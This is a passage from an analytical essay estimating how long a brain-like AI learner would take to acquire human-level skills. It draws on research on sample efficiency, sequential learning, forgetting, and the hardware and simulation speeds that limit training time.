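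According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), the contestants may go over the text ten times and use as much computation as they like. That makes sense for engineers who are short of data, but it complicates a comparison with people. Byrnes's example is AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing about 40 million games against itself. He would still consider the 40 million games important even if someone showed that AlphaZero could learn the rules from only 100 real games and simulate the rest. A person going over an old memory isn't paying much attention to anything new, so replay uses up some of her waking life. Replay should therefore count towards Y, unless the machine can do it very fast or in the background.

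Models learn less well from the language that young children hear. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on transcripts from individual children aged 6 to 36 months. With more data, the models improved acceptably on grammar, but they improved more slowly on meaning and knowledge of the world than models trained on synthetic text. Results varied a lot from child to child.

Adding sight hasn't solved this problem. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) trained two standard kinds of vision-language model on 863 hours of video from cameras that infants wore on their heads, along with transcripts of the speech. When tested on matching words and sentences to pictures, the models scored 50.5% and 53.6%, where guessing would get 50%. The same kinds of model scored 62% and 67% after training on a similar amount of carefully captioned pictures. When the researchers shuffled the captions, the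 scores fell to chance. A text-only model trained on the infants' transcripts scored 73% on tests of grammar, where chance was also 50%.

Matching sentences to pictures is hard because people often talk to babies about things that aren't in view. Children may get around this by following someone's gaze, noticing where they point or remembering what happened a minute ago, but the models had no good way to do those things. 863 hours is also only about three months of an infant's waking life. Three-month-old babies don't match sentences to pictures either, so the result doesn't show that the models learn more slowly than children. A fairer test would need several thousand hours from one child.

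Vision on its own looks much more promising. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, trained a network on 868 hours of video from the same project. The network sees one full frame and a tenth of another from a fraction of a second later, and has to fill in the rest. The first frame shows what things look like, so the network mostly has to learn how they move.

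The researchers then use the network for other tasks without further training. To find the edges of an object, for example, they give the network a made-up movement of one small patch of the object and see which other parts it predicts will move too. The trained network judged which of two points was farther away with over 90% accuracy. It scored close to 100% on most tests of what happens when a hand pushes, lifts or removes something, and it tracked motion nearly as well as specialised systems that had learned from human labels. A version trained on only 132 hours of video from a single child did about as well on most tasks, even when it saw the clips just once and roughly in order of the child's age.

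This is the best evidence so far that a machine can learn a human skill from a human amount of data. It also bears on the argument about evolution, because the built-in part was small. It consisted of the network's design, the learning method and short programs for extracting depth, motion and objects. The design mattered, since versions that hid equal amounts of both frames did substantially worse. However, the system can't use language, name objects or follow an object that stays hidden for a while. The result suggests that a machine can learn the first months of seeing at a human rate, but nearly all of Y remains untested.

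Some researchers start from neuroscience instead. The best-known example is Monty, an open-source system from the Thousand Brains Project. Its design follows the entrepreneur Jeff Hawkins's theory that the cortex consists of many similar columns, each of which learns complete models of objects. A learning module moves a simulated sensor over an object and records which features it finds at which locations. Several modules can vote on what the object is. In tests with a standard set of 77 household objects, Monty learned to recognise an object and its orientation from a few views, and it could learn new objects without forgetting old ones.

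That is closer to how a child learns about a cup than anything a language model does. But Monty's designers gave it three-dimensional coordinates and a way of storing shapes, so it didn't have to discover that the world contains solid objects in space. Monty can recognise cups, but it doesn't use language or pursue long-term plans, so nobody can yet use it to measure how many years of experience a brain-like learner needs.

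### What this does to the estimate

Byrnes's argument depends on the machine having both similar algorithms and similar data to a person, and the second condition is less secure than it sounds. He expects developers to train mostly on videos, books and virtual worlds, whereas a child can pick things up and ask questions. Choosing your own experience should help, though Gwern doubts that it helps much, since children will choose to watch the same video hundreds of times. Well-chosen training data might even work better than an ordinary childhood, but in that case human sample efficiency is no longer direct evidence of how long the training would take.

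Missing innate knowledge could add years to the machine's training. Suppose developers copied the learning algorithm but very little of what a newborn has built in, and the machine took 11 times as long as a child to learn what children learn in their first two years. (The 11 comes from the game with all its cues hidden, and is only an illustration.) A child is awake for about 8,000 hours in those two years, so the machine would need another 80,000 hours, or about nine years. The range for Y would rise from 4 to 12 years to about 13 to 21.

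A machine that learned like today's language models would need far more experience than a person. If it needed 1,000 times as much, which is roughly the gap that the Chinchilla formula leaves even for a model of unlimited size, Y would be 4,000 to 12,000 years. A single learner running at 100 times human speed would still take 40 to 120 years to get through it.

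## Which parts of learning have to happen in order?

The figure of 40 to 120 years assumes that one learner goes through all the experience. Many copies could split up the experience and finish sooner, but only where the parts don't have to come in order.

Some parts of learning may have to happen in order, for four reasons. A lesson may require knowledge from an earlier one, or it may depend on an outcome that takes a long time to arrive. A brain may need time or sleep to consolidate what it has learned. And in a learner that adjusts itself after every moment, each adjustment starts from the result of the previous one. Some of these delays are in subjective time and others in calendar time.

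### Prerequisites and the critical path

Byrnes gives an example from mathematics. People learn multiplication before exponentiation, and exponentiation before nonabelian cohomology, a very abstract kind of algebra. Exponentiation is repeated multiplication, so a machine would also have to learn multiplication first.

Project planners call the longest chain of dependent tasks the critical path. It sets a minimum time for the whole project, however many people work on it. Suppose a machine's syllabus has 20,000 hours of material, with these invented figures:

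| Subject | Hours | What it needs first | Earliest finish (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects and movement | 1,000 | Nothing | 1,000 |
| Everyday language | 2,000 | Objects and movement | 3,000 |
| School mathematics | 1,000 | Everyday language | 4,000 |
| University physics | 2,000 | School mathematics | 6,000 |
| 14 other subjects, 1,000 hours each | 14,000 | Everyday language | 4,000 |

One learner would take 20,000 subjective hours, but it could instead split into six copies after the first 3,000. One copy would go on to study mathematics and physics, and the other five would divide the remaining subjects, taking at most three each. All six would finish by hour 6,000, and a seventh copy wouldn't help. The gain from copies, p, is 20,000 / 6,000, or about 3.3. At 100 times human speed, the 6,000 subjective hours take 60 hours of real time, compared with 200 for the single learner.

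This assumes that the copies can merge what they have learned without loss or delay, which may not be true. Even if they can, the total can't fall below 6,000 subjective hours. Programmers call this kind of limit Amdahl's law.

Nobody has drawn up such a table for a real childhood. Judging from school, the longest chain may be much shorter than the total, because children study many subjects side by side. If mathematics takes a sixth of their 12,000 hours of lessons, the chain from counting to calculus is only about 2,000 hours long. Life outside school is harder to divide up, since a teenager's understanding of her friends, for example, may draw on almost everything that has happened to her.

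The usual order of lessons isn't always necessary, either. In 1993 the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman trained a small network to predict the next word in an artificial language in which some sentences had nested clauses. The network failed when it was trained on complex sentences from the start, but succeeded when he began with simple sentences and gradually added complex ones. It also succeeded on the full language if he gave it a very short memory at first and lengthened it later. Elman called this "starting small" and suggested that young children's limited memories might help them learn. But when Douglas Rohde and David Plaut ran similar experiments in 1999, their networks learned at least as well from the full language, and starting small sometimes made them learn worse.

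Later tests mostly support Rohde and Plaut. In 2021 Xiaoxia Wu and colleagues trained image classifiers with easy examples first, hard examples first, or examples in random order. The order made little difference in ordinary training, but starting with easy examples helped when training time was short or some labels were wrong. Many contestants in the first round of BabyLM also tried ordering their texts, but few gained much.

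These networks usually see each example several times, so an example that comes too early isn't wasted. A learner that sees most things only once could be more sensitive to order. Wu's team also found that order helped when training time was limited, as it would be for developers trying to shorten an expensive training run.

### Waiting for results

Cotra's "effective horizon length" is the amount of data, measured in subjective seconds, that a learner has to process on average to tell whether a change to itself has made it better or worse. Feedback is almost immediate for a network that predicts the next word, but may take years for someone running a company. The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* points out that nobody can make an AI in a data centre practise founding companies a billion times a day. Even playing a billion ten-hour video games would take ten billion hours.

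Long horizons make Cotra's estimates much bigger. Epoch AI notes that in one of her scenarios, which starts from the size of the human genome, a single data point lasts several years. A learner that needed a thousand data points of three years each, one after another, would need 3,000 years. Horizon length was also one of Cotra's reasons for doubting that a human lifetime's worth of computation would be enough, because she thought that would probably require a training task with a horizon of only 1 to 10 seconds. Byrnes replies in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* that he sees no reason for the brain's algorithm to follow the scaling laws of deep networks.

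Human experience supports him. By age 20, a person has had time for at most four five-year projects in a row, and hardly anyone has completed even one. Yet some people go on to run projects that last for decades, so they can't have learned to do it mainly from final results. The AI Futures Project suggests that they treat a big project as a series of smaller ones. It also thinks that evolution gave people a head start.

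*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) calculates that a language model gets about 3 bits of information from each token when it learns to predict text. If it produces a million tokens on a long task and then learns only whether it succeeded, it gets at most one bit from all of them, which is about three million times less per token.

According to the essay, these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and partial credit can provide more information. Models have since learned to complete software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, so slow feedback has been less of an obstacle than the ratio would lead one to expect. A learner with a good world model should do better still, because it can learn from every surprise along the way, just as someone running a company can tell that a meeting went badly without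 waiting to see whether the company goes bankrupt.

Waiting for an outcome counts as subjective time if the outcome happens in a simulation, and as part of r if it happens in the real world. Copies can wait simultaneously, so a hundred attempts at a one-year project could take only one year. But if the learner has to see the result of each attempt before planning the next, five one-year attempts take five years, however fast the computer is. Adult competence probably doesn't require many attempts like that in sequence, since 20-year-olds have been through so few.

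### Time to settle

People remember more if they spread their study out. In 2008 Nicholas Cepeda and colleagues reported an experiment in which more than 1,300 people learned obscure facts, reviewed them after a gap and took a test later. For a test almost a year after the review, the best gap was about three weeks. People also often remember things better after a night's sleep than after the same number of hours awake.

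Some of this is probably just biology. To strengthen a connection permanently, a neuron has to make new proteins, which can take hours, while a computer can store a changed parameter immediately. Delays like this add calendar time to human learning but wouldn't slow a machine.

Other delays may come from the learning method. In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the brain stores new memories quickly in the hippocampus and then replays them to the cortex, mixed with older ones, so that new learning doesn't overwrite old. A machine with the same design might also need replay, but replay can be fast. Recordings from sleeping rats show the hippocampus replaying a run along a track up to about 20 times faster than the rat ran it. At that speed, replaying a 15-hour day would take 45 minutes, and replaying it ten times would take seven and a half hours, about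 a night's sleep. The earlier range of 6 to 20 subjective years already allows for human amounts of sleep.

The three-week gap might also shrink. If it helps because the learner has other experiences between the two sessions, a learner running at 100 times human speed could fit three subjective weeks into five hours of real time. Nobody knows how much of the spacing effect depends on this intervening experience.

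### Updates that build on one another

A person's brain changes all the time, so what she learns at noon depends on what she learned at eleven. If her brain made one adjustment per waking second, it would make about 400 million sequential adjustments by age 20. Ordinary neural networks are trained with far fewer sequential updates because they average over a batch of examples before each one, so the order of examples within a batch makes no difference. In one 2026 experiment on language models, each update covered about half a million tokens, or about 30 hours of reading for a person.

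We don't know whether a brain-like learner could also learn in batches. If it couldn't, this would be a serious limit on subjective time, because it would apply to all of Y. Batches are also less useful when the learner's own behaviour determines what happens next. For example, an infant can't practise turning round until she can take a few steps.

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, argue that many important problems in machine learning need more sequential computing steps, which extra parallel processors can't replace. They use Sudoku as an example. Helpers speed up an easy puzzle, where many of the blanks can be filled in independently, but they are much less use in a hard one, where each blank depends on the others.

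Liu and colleagues formally define a problem as parallel if a circuit of reasonable width can solve it in a number of layers that grows only as some power of the logarithm of the input's size. For an input of a million items, the logarithm is about 20, so the circuit might need 20 layers, or 400 (20 squared), instead of a million. They call every other problem inherently serial. They assume that some problems with efficient solutions are serial in this sense, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

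They apply the idea to learning by trial and error. To judge a way of behaving, the learner needs to know how much reward it brings, and the reward at step 1,000 depends on the situation after step 999. Running many trials side by side gives a more reliable average but doesn't shorten any single trial. In principle, a computer could guess complete trials at random and check them all at once, but the number of guesses needed would grow exponentially with the length of the trial.

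The argument applies to the worst case, as Liu and colleagues point out, and an approximate answer that a parallel machine can find is often good enough. The bigger limitation for estimating training time is that it is about the number of computing steps, and a fast chip can perform a great many of those in one subjective second. The argument is a good reason to want hardware that runs sequential steps quickly, but we can't use it to estimate how many subjective years a learner needs.

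### Early experience that can't wait

Order can also matter because early experience changes what a learner can learn later. An infant who has a cataract in one eye may see poorly with that eye for life, even after surgeons remove the cataract, and the damage is worse if the cataract came early or stayed long. Deaf adults who learned their first language late show that language has a similar sensitive period. The ability to learn a second language seems to decline later. In 2018, Joshua Hartshorne and colleagues used an online grammar quiz taken by about 670,000 people to estimate that the ability to learn English grammar holds until about age 17 and then falls. Other researchers have disputed the exact age.

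In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) found a pattern like sensitive periods in artificial networks, which lack the chemical changes biologists usually use to explain these periods in the brain. They trained a network to name the objects in small photographs, blurring the pictures for the first part of training to imitate a cataract. They then gave it 160 passes through the sharp pictures, as many as a normal network got.

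If the blur lasted longer than the first 40 to 60 passes, the network never recovered, and it made up to three times as many errors as normal. Forty passes of blur did the most harm when they began around the 30th pass, and hardly any when they began much later. Turning the pictures upside down had no lasting effect. Even random noise did less damage than blur, because blur taught the network that pictures have no fine detail. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) extended the finding to some of the simplest layered networks, so it doesn't seem to depend on one elaborate design.

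These windows close after a certain amount of training, so a faster machine gets through them sooner. They don't set a minimum length for a childhood. But if a brain-like learner had critical periods like these, developers couldn't repair some faults in its early vision or language, and each such fault would add another full run to n. The evidence comes from small image classifiers, though, and may not apply to a brain-like learner.

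### Learners that stiffen or forget

Long experience is only useful to a learner that can keep learning. Artificial networks can fail at this by losing plasticity, meaning they get worse at learning new things, or through catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old skills.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the first problem most clearly, in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. They used photographs in 1,000 categories to make a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two categories apart. A network would learn to tell cats from houses, for example, then stop signs from school buses. The tasks didn't get harder, so any decline had to come from the network. It got up to 88% right on early tasks, but by the 2,000th it did about as well as a simple linear network, or worse.

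Something similar happened with a simulated ant learning to walk. Its performance got worse each time the friction of the floor changed. Even with constant friction, it improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and by 20 million it was failing every time. Several popular training techniques made the loss of plasticity worse.

A fairly simple remedy is to reset a tiny fraction of the network's least-used units at each step, giving them random values like those at the start of training. This kept the image networks learning for as long as the researchers tested them. Penalising large parameters also helped in many cases. So loss of plasticity is a fault of particular training methods and needn't affect every network.

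Language models also get worse at learning new things as they train, though much more gradually. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) repeatedly cycled models of 5 million to 314 million parameters through eight languages, training on 5 billion tokens at a time. After each cycle, they tested how quickly a copy could learn Vietnamese. All the models eventually learned it more slowly, but the slowdown began later in the bigger ones. The trend suggests that it would begin after about 1.8 trillion tokens in a model with one billion parameters, and after about 9 trillion in one with seven billion. The effects were small, mostly a few per cent or less. Three of the smaller models also slowed down when the researchers mixed all eight languages from the start, so abrupt switches between languages aren't the only cause.

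It's hard to translate this into a human lifetime, because nobody knows whether the amount of data or the number of updates would matter for a brain-like machine. Even the smallest model trained on tens of billions of tokens before it started becoming harder to change, which is roughly a hundred times as many words as a person meets by adulthood. But that training took fewer than 100,000 updates, and a learner that updated once a second would make that many in little more than a day.

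Forgetting is the more immediate problem for today's models. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a model twenty invented facts one at a time, such as the existence of a metal that melts when it gets cold. After all twenty, the model correctly answered only 1% of questions about the first nineteen if each fact had been taught by repeating the same statement, compared with 46% if each had been taught with 24 varied examples.

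How well the model remembered an earlier fact depended on how the later facts were taught. In a separate test, its accuracy on an earlier fact was about 46% after varied teaching of ten later facts and about 8% after repetitive teaching, regardless of how the earlier fact had been taught. Some of the lost knowledge was still there in a sense, since even when the model failed every question about a fact, it usually gave the original statement a much higher probability than it had before training.

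Skills may be easier to keep. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of the same model and gave one of them an expert's worked example in its prompt. They had the other version write its own answers and trained it to match the first version's predictions. One model trained this way learned to answer science questions, then use software tools, then reason about medical cases, without getting worse at the earlier skills. A model trained on the examples in the ordinary way lost each skill when training on the next one began.

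However, training a model on its own answers doesn't fully prevent forgetting. When O'Neill and colleagues used a similar method, the model kept only 27% to 31% of its earlier facts, and *iSDFT* (2026) cites other work in which such training failed to preserve old abilities.

Replay does better. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) had a model generate text resembling its original training data, then trained it to preserve its predictions on that text while it learned something new. This almost eliminated forgetting, even when the model made large adjustments. Making smaller adjustments also reduced forgetting without replay, but halving their size roughly doubled the number of steps. A learner that can avoid forgetting only by learning slowly therefore needs more serial experience, because it must take more steps in sequence.

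The method failed when a model had no spare capacity. A network with 6 million parameters that had trained on 100 billion tokens (about 17,000 per parameter) could learn more Spanish only by losing some of its English. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter had plenty of spare capacity. A brain has so many synapses for each word it hears or reads that a machine of similar size should have far more capacity than it needs, even though it has to learn much more than language.

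Some developers avoid the problem by keeping new knowledge outside the network. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that store what they learn in written memories or libraries of reusable skills. Adding a fact this way doesn't overwrite anything in the network's parameters, and other copies of the system can read it immediately. But a child who has read a good book about cycling still has to practise to learn to ride, and much of what children learn may also take practice.

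## Could the learner itself run faster than a human brain?

A learner that has to take its lessons in order can still finish sooner if its computer processes each lesson faster. Neurons rarely fire more than about a hundred times a second, while a chip completes a billion or more steps a second, making it roughly ten million times faster per step. Byrnes argues that even if engineers were 100,000 times worse than the brain at doing the work in parallel, they could still run the learner at 100 times human speed. But he chose the 100,000 figure for the sake of argument and says he isn't an expert on parallel computing.

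### An estimate from AlphaStar

Cotra estimates the computation in a human upbringing from the researcher Joseph Carlsmith's median figure for the brain, about 10^15 operations a second. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so the total is about 10^24 operations. AlphaStar's training used about 10^23 operations in 14 days. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, Byrnes reasons that ten times as much computation should take 140 days at the same rate. Thirty years is about 11,000 days, so the learner would go through 30 years of experience about 80 times as fast as a person.

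Carlsmith's median falls within a very wide range. One of Carlsmith's methods, described by Byrnes in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), estimates that the brain's synapses receive between 10^13 and 10^15 signals a second and allows 1 to 100 operations for each signal. That gives 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. AlphaStar's hardware averaged about 8 × 10^16 operations a second, so a learner running on it would be about 8,000 times faster than a person at the bottom of the range, 80 times faster in the middle, and slightly slower at the top.

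Developers have since used much bigger machines. GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10^25 operations, mostly in 2022. Even if the training took the whole year, it averaged 6 × 10^17 operations a second, or 600 times Carlsmith's median.

But these figures cover only arithmetic. AlphaStar kept its chips busy by playing many separate games at once, whereas a single brain-like learner would have to be split across hundreds of chips that constantly exchange signals. Byrnes points out that his 140-day figure depends on the new algorithm being at least as easy to split across chips as AlphaStar's.

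### Sending signals between chips

The research group AI Impacts has compared brains and computers by how fast they pass signals. It used a benchmark in which a computer follows links through a huge random network, and estimated that the brain's signalling is equivalent to between 1.8 × 10^13 and 6.4 × 10^14 links a second. The fastest supercomputer on this benchmark reached 2.4 × 10^13 in 2014 and 10^14 in 2021. The 2021 record was therefore between about a sixth of the brain's rate and six times it. If this is the right comparison, a brain-like learner on such a machine might take decades to mature.

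Byrnes thinks the benchmark is harder than the real task. Its links join random points, so on a large machine nearly every one leads from one chip to another. Most connections in a brain are short. He imagines dividing a brain of a million cubic millimetres among 400 chips, so that each chip handles a cube 13.5 mm across. Signals would have to leave a chip in two cases:

- The brain has about 160,000 km of long, insulated fibres. If each is 5 cm long and carries 0.1 to 2 signals a second, they account for 0.3 to 6 billion signals a second.
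- Some short fibres happen to cross the boundary between two cubes. Byrnes estimates that they carry 8 to 160 billion signals a second.

The total is a few thousand times smaller than AI Impacts' estimate, which would leave plenty of room for a fast learner.

Byrnes advises readers to treat the numbers with great caution. A colleague counted fibres in three small samples of brain tissue and found about 17 times as many per square metre, which would reduce the savings from a few thousand-fold to one or two hundred-fold. Adding chips to speed up the learner would also reduce the savings. With 400,000 chips instead of 400, each cube would be a tenth as wide, and about ten times as many short fibres would cross a boundary.

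### How fast brain simulations run

Engineers can now simulate a network as big as a human brain. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer. Messages between the simulation's processes averaged only 357 bytes. The supercomputer's network works best with packets of several thousand bytes, so sending each message separately would have used about 4% of its capacity. The researchers therefore bundled messages going the same way.

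Their traffic figures also give a rough check on Byrnes's argument. Each of the roughly 295,000 processes sent signals to about 19,000 others on average, which is only 6% of the total but far more than its immediate neighbours. But the pieces of brain were several hundred times smaller than the ones Byrnes imagines, so a larger share of their signals had to leave them.

Delays in sending signals between nodes could be a bigger problem than the volume of data. Many simulations advance in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, so at 100 times human speed each step has to finish in a microsecond. A single hop between LineShine's nodes takes slightly longer than that. Most signals don't have to arrive within one step, because signals also take time to travel through a real brain. In the simulation by Feng and colleagues, signals had an average of 76 steps to arrive, but some had only one.

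Large simulations have usually run much slower than real brains. In 2013, Japan's K computer took about 40 minutes to simulate one second of activity in a network of 1.7 billion neurons. In 2025, the Fugaku supercomputer took about 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity in a much more detailed model of a mouse's whole cortex, with 9 million neurons.

Small networks can run faster than real time. Researchers often compare machines on a model of one square millimetre of cortex, with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, set the current record and list the best earlier results:

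| Year | Hardware | Speed compared with a real brain |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, a machine designed for simulating brains | 1 |
| 2022 | Ordinary server processors | 1.9 |
| 2023 | One RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 35 boards of reprogrammable chips | 20 |
| 2026 | Four Graphcore chips, with memory beside every core | 22.7 |

When Schöfmann and colleagues doubled the number of chips to eight, the best speed fell to 15.6 times real time. Updating the neurons takes so little work that the simulation gains more from keeping everything close together than from adding chips. A human brain has about as many synapses as 330,000 of these patches, and nobody has run anything near that size at 20 times real time. The benchmark also keeps the connections fixed, so it leaves out the extra computation that learning would require.

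Neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate neurons, can run faster. BrainScaleS-2, developed in Heidelberg, uses analog circuits whose voltages behave like a neuron's, and according to *The BrainScaleS-2 multi-chip system* (2025) it runs about 1,000 times faster than biology. But each chip has only 131,072 synapses, so the square millimetre of cortex would need more than 2,000 chips, and a whole brain about 760 million. The researchers are aiming for a system of at least 120 chips. BrainScaleS-2 therefore doesn't show that anyone could build a whole brain from these circuits.

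### Running the algorithm instead of the neurons

A machine that ran the brain's algorithm directly wouldn't have to simulate neurons, and Byrnes uses video games to show how much computation that could save. The Super Nintendo, a 1990 console, ran at about 3 megahertz. Reproducing its behaviour perfectly at normal speed took a 3-gigahertz computer, a thousand times faster. Less faithful programs had run the same games well enough on 25-megahertz computers in the 1990s.

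The cortex contains groups of about 100 neurons, called minicolumns, and a programmer might be able to write each group's job as a single function. Byrnes is therefore comfortable dividing the brain's computation by about 100, though he says he is giving that figure without justification. A program written this way should also send fewer signals between chips.

The general point is convincing, and it makes simulation speeds a pessimistic guide to how fast the learner could run. But the console programs that needed less computing power often needed patches for particular games. Their programmers also knew exactly what the console was supposed to do, whereas nobody knows which details of the brain are safe to leave out. Leaving out detail could reduce the computation by a factor of 100 or hardly at all, and early versions would probably keep some unnecessary detail because their designers couldn't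 identify it.

### One fast copy or many slower ones?

Suppose a developer has 300 graphics processors (GPUs), each with enough raw computing power for one brain. Byrnes asked Jacob Cannell, a programmer who writes about brains and AI hardware, why anyone would use the GPUs to run 300 copies at human speed instead of one copy at 300 times human speed. Cannell answered that the single copy would reach human speed at best.

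His reason is memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data from its memory. A modern GPU can do about 10^15 simple operations a second but fetch only about 10^12 bytes, so it has to do roughly a thousand operations with each byte to run at full speed. That's easy with a thousand copies of the same network, because the chip can fetch each connection's strength once and use it for all of them. With one copy, the chip uses each strength once and then has to wait for the next.

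In a comment on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Cannell estimates the hardware needed to run one brain at human speed. If the brain handles 10^14 signals a second and the computer has to fetch one byte for each, the computer must fetch 10^14 bytes a second. An RTX 4090 can fetch 10^12 bytes a second, so it would take about 100 of these cards.

However, 100 cards couldn't hold the brain. At one byte per synapse, 10^14 synapses take up 100 terabytes, and each card has 24 gigabytes, so a developer would need more than 4,000. Those cards could together read about 4 × 10^15 bytes a second from memory, 42 times the rate Cannell says human speed requires. Nvidia's data-centre chips have almost the same ratio of bandwidth to memory. On these figures, any cluster just large enough to hold one brain could run it at about 40 times human speed, if the connections between chips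 were fast enough.

The learner would also have to fetch only the synapses in use at each moment. GPUs are bad at this because they work best when they read long blocks of numbers and multiply all of them, including the zeros. Cannell thinks a brain model on a GPU would have to read its whole memory this way about 100 times per subjective second. At that rate, a cluster that can read its whole memory 42 times a second would run the learner at less than half human speed. The learner's speed therefore depends heavily on whether programmers could arrange the algorithm to skip the synapses it isn't using. The cortex benchmark suggests that hardware can help, since the Graphcore chips, which can reach scattered data quickly, were about six times as fast as the gaming card.

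Language models provide a practical test of Cannell's argument. In May 2025, Nvidia reported that a server with eight of its Blackwell GPUs could run Llama 4 Maverick, a large open model, at just over 1,000 tokens a second for a single user. When set up to maximize total output for many users, the same server produced 72,000 tokens a second. Cannell is right, then, that running one copy wastes most of the hardware. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* suggests that a lone user might pay a thousand times as much as one who shares the hardware, but the difference in throughput here was about 70-fold.

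But a developer in a hurry could accept the waste, because the lone copy still produced about 750 words (a thousand tokens) a second, about 200 times as fast as a person reads. The chip company Cerebras reached about 2,500 tokens a second with the same model that month, using a chip the size of a dinner plate with memory beside its cores.

A brain-like learner would be harder to speed up than Maverick, which uses only 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. Part of Nvidia's speed also came from a small helper model that predicted several tokens ahead for the big model to check all at once. Maverick was also already trained, whereas a brain-like learner would have to keep writing changes back to memory.

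Future GPUs may not help much. In slides from 2026, the computer architect John Hennessy expects the gap between processors and memory to keep growing. The stacked memory in AI chips carries about 15 times as much data per channel as ordinary memory, but each request takes as long or slightly longer. However, chip companies design for today's training methods. In *Hardware hedging*, Gwern considers the possibility that training will become highly serial. If it does, chip companies would have a strong reason to build chips that run one copy of a model quickly.

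### One gaming GPU or a thousand?

Byrnes gives a 75% chance that a single RTX 4090 could run a human-level AI at human speed, once developers had spent a few years making the algorithm efficient. The card can do about 8 × 10^13 operations a second, and he considers 10^14 a very conservative upper limit on what the AI would need. The median of 108 forecasts on the website Metaculus in early 2023 was far higher, at 3 × 10^17 operations a second, although that question set a lower bar for the AI.

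Byrnes also disagrees with Cannell about memory. He guesses that about a tenth of the cortex mainly stores the kind of information found in a language model, which he thinks would fit in 10^10 bits. The whole cortex would then hold about 10 gigabytes, and the card could read all of it 100 times a second. Most of it probably isn't in use at any moment anyway, which is why people sometimes need a reminder to recall something they know.

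Cannell objects that compactly stored information takes more computation to retrieve. Byrnes doubts that the brain uses extra storage to save computation, because GPT-3 seems to use less computation per "thought" than the language areas of the cortex do. But in 2024 he made two corrections. After a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books, he raised his limit to 100 gigabytes. He also accepted that a learner needs spare capacity to keep track of many unlikely ideas until it has enough evidence to drop them. He stands by his 75%, but 100 gigabytes wouldn't fit on the card, and the spare capacity would matter most during training.

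In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that one gaming GPU could also train the AI from scratch. He expects training to take a thousandth of the computation used for language models in 2022, which would be about 2 × 10^22 operations if GPT-4 is the comparison. A GPU doing 10^14 to 10^15 operations a second would need between eight months and six years. Byrnes says it might take "many months", which fits the faster end of that range.

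He expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, which are data-centre GPUs. At about 10^15 operations a second each, the GPUs would finish in 23 days, not far from his forecast of a couple of weeks. That forecast assumes a speed-up of at least 100 over a human childhood, but the speed-up includes gains from running parallel copies and from avoiding the time that children waste, so it isn't an estimate of s alone.

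Reading from memory might slow this machine down more than arithmetic. Ten H100s can read about 33 terabytes a second from memory. If running at human speed means reading all of the learner's stored data 100 times a second, they could run a 10-gigabyte learner at about 33 times human speed, but a 100-gigabyte learner at only about 3 times human speed.

Knoche thinks training would need at least 1,000 times as much computation as the best gaming GPU can supply, because the learner would have to replay each experience, update its world model and imagine what might have happened next. He is much less sure about running a finished system, which could be much smaller than the one developers trained. Byrnes replies that he bases his estimate mainly on how much computing the brain does, not on its sample efficiency. He adds that if he is wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more, the most likely reason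 is that researchers will have missed an important principle and made up for it with brute force.

This dispute matters a lot for who could train a brain-like AI, but less for how long the training would take. A large company could easily afford a thousand gaming GPUs, which can do about 10^17 operations a second, less than GPT-4's hardware averaged in 2022. The extra work would slow training only if it had to happen in sequence or didn't divide well among the chips. Imagined futures, at least, should be easy to run in parallel.

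### A range for s

For a well-optimised learner on data-centre hardware, s is plausibly about 10 to 100, leaving aside whether its world could run that fast. The AlphaStar comparison gives an s of 80, the memory calculation gives about 40 and the best simulation of a patch of cortex gives 23. Their rough agreement is mildly reassuring because they rest on different assumptions, but none of them comes from a working learner.

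The true figure could easily fall outside the range. If developers had to simulate neurons in detail, or if the algorithm couldn't skip inactive connections, the learner might run at human speed or slower. If the algorithm were much simpler than the neurons that run it, 1,000 times human speed would be possible, especially on chips designed for the purpose.

The first working version would probably run slower than later ones. Byrnes doubts this would much affect the main training run, since nobody would want to wait a year for a result when they could spend a few months speeding up the code first.

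## Could the learner's world run faster than the real one?

A cup that falls off a table takes about 0.4 seconds to hit the floor. A learner running at 100 times human speed would wait 40 subjective seconds for the crash. In the ordinary world, such a learner would spend nearly all its time waiting, so the speed-up factor s also depends on how fast its experience can arrive. That varies a lot from one kind of experience to another:

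| Source of experience | What sets the pace | Possible speed for one learner, compared with ordinary life |
|---|---|---|
| Books and other text | The learner | As fast as it can read |
| Recorded video | The learner | As fast as it can watch |
| Conversation with AI systems | How fast the other system writes | About 15 to 300 |
| Physics simulators | The computer running the simulation | Hundreds for one simple body, perhaps 10 for a detailed scene |
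| Worlds that a neural network generates | The network | About 1 in 2025 |
| Conversation with people | The people | 1 |
| Physical work | Machinery, materials and living things | 1 |

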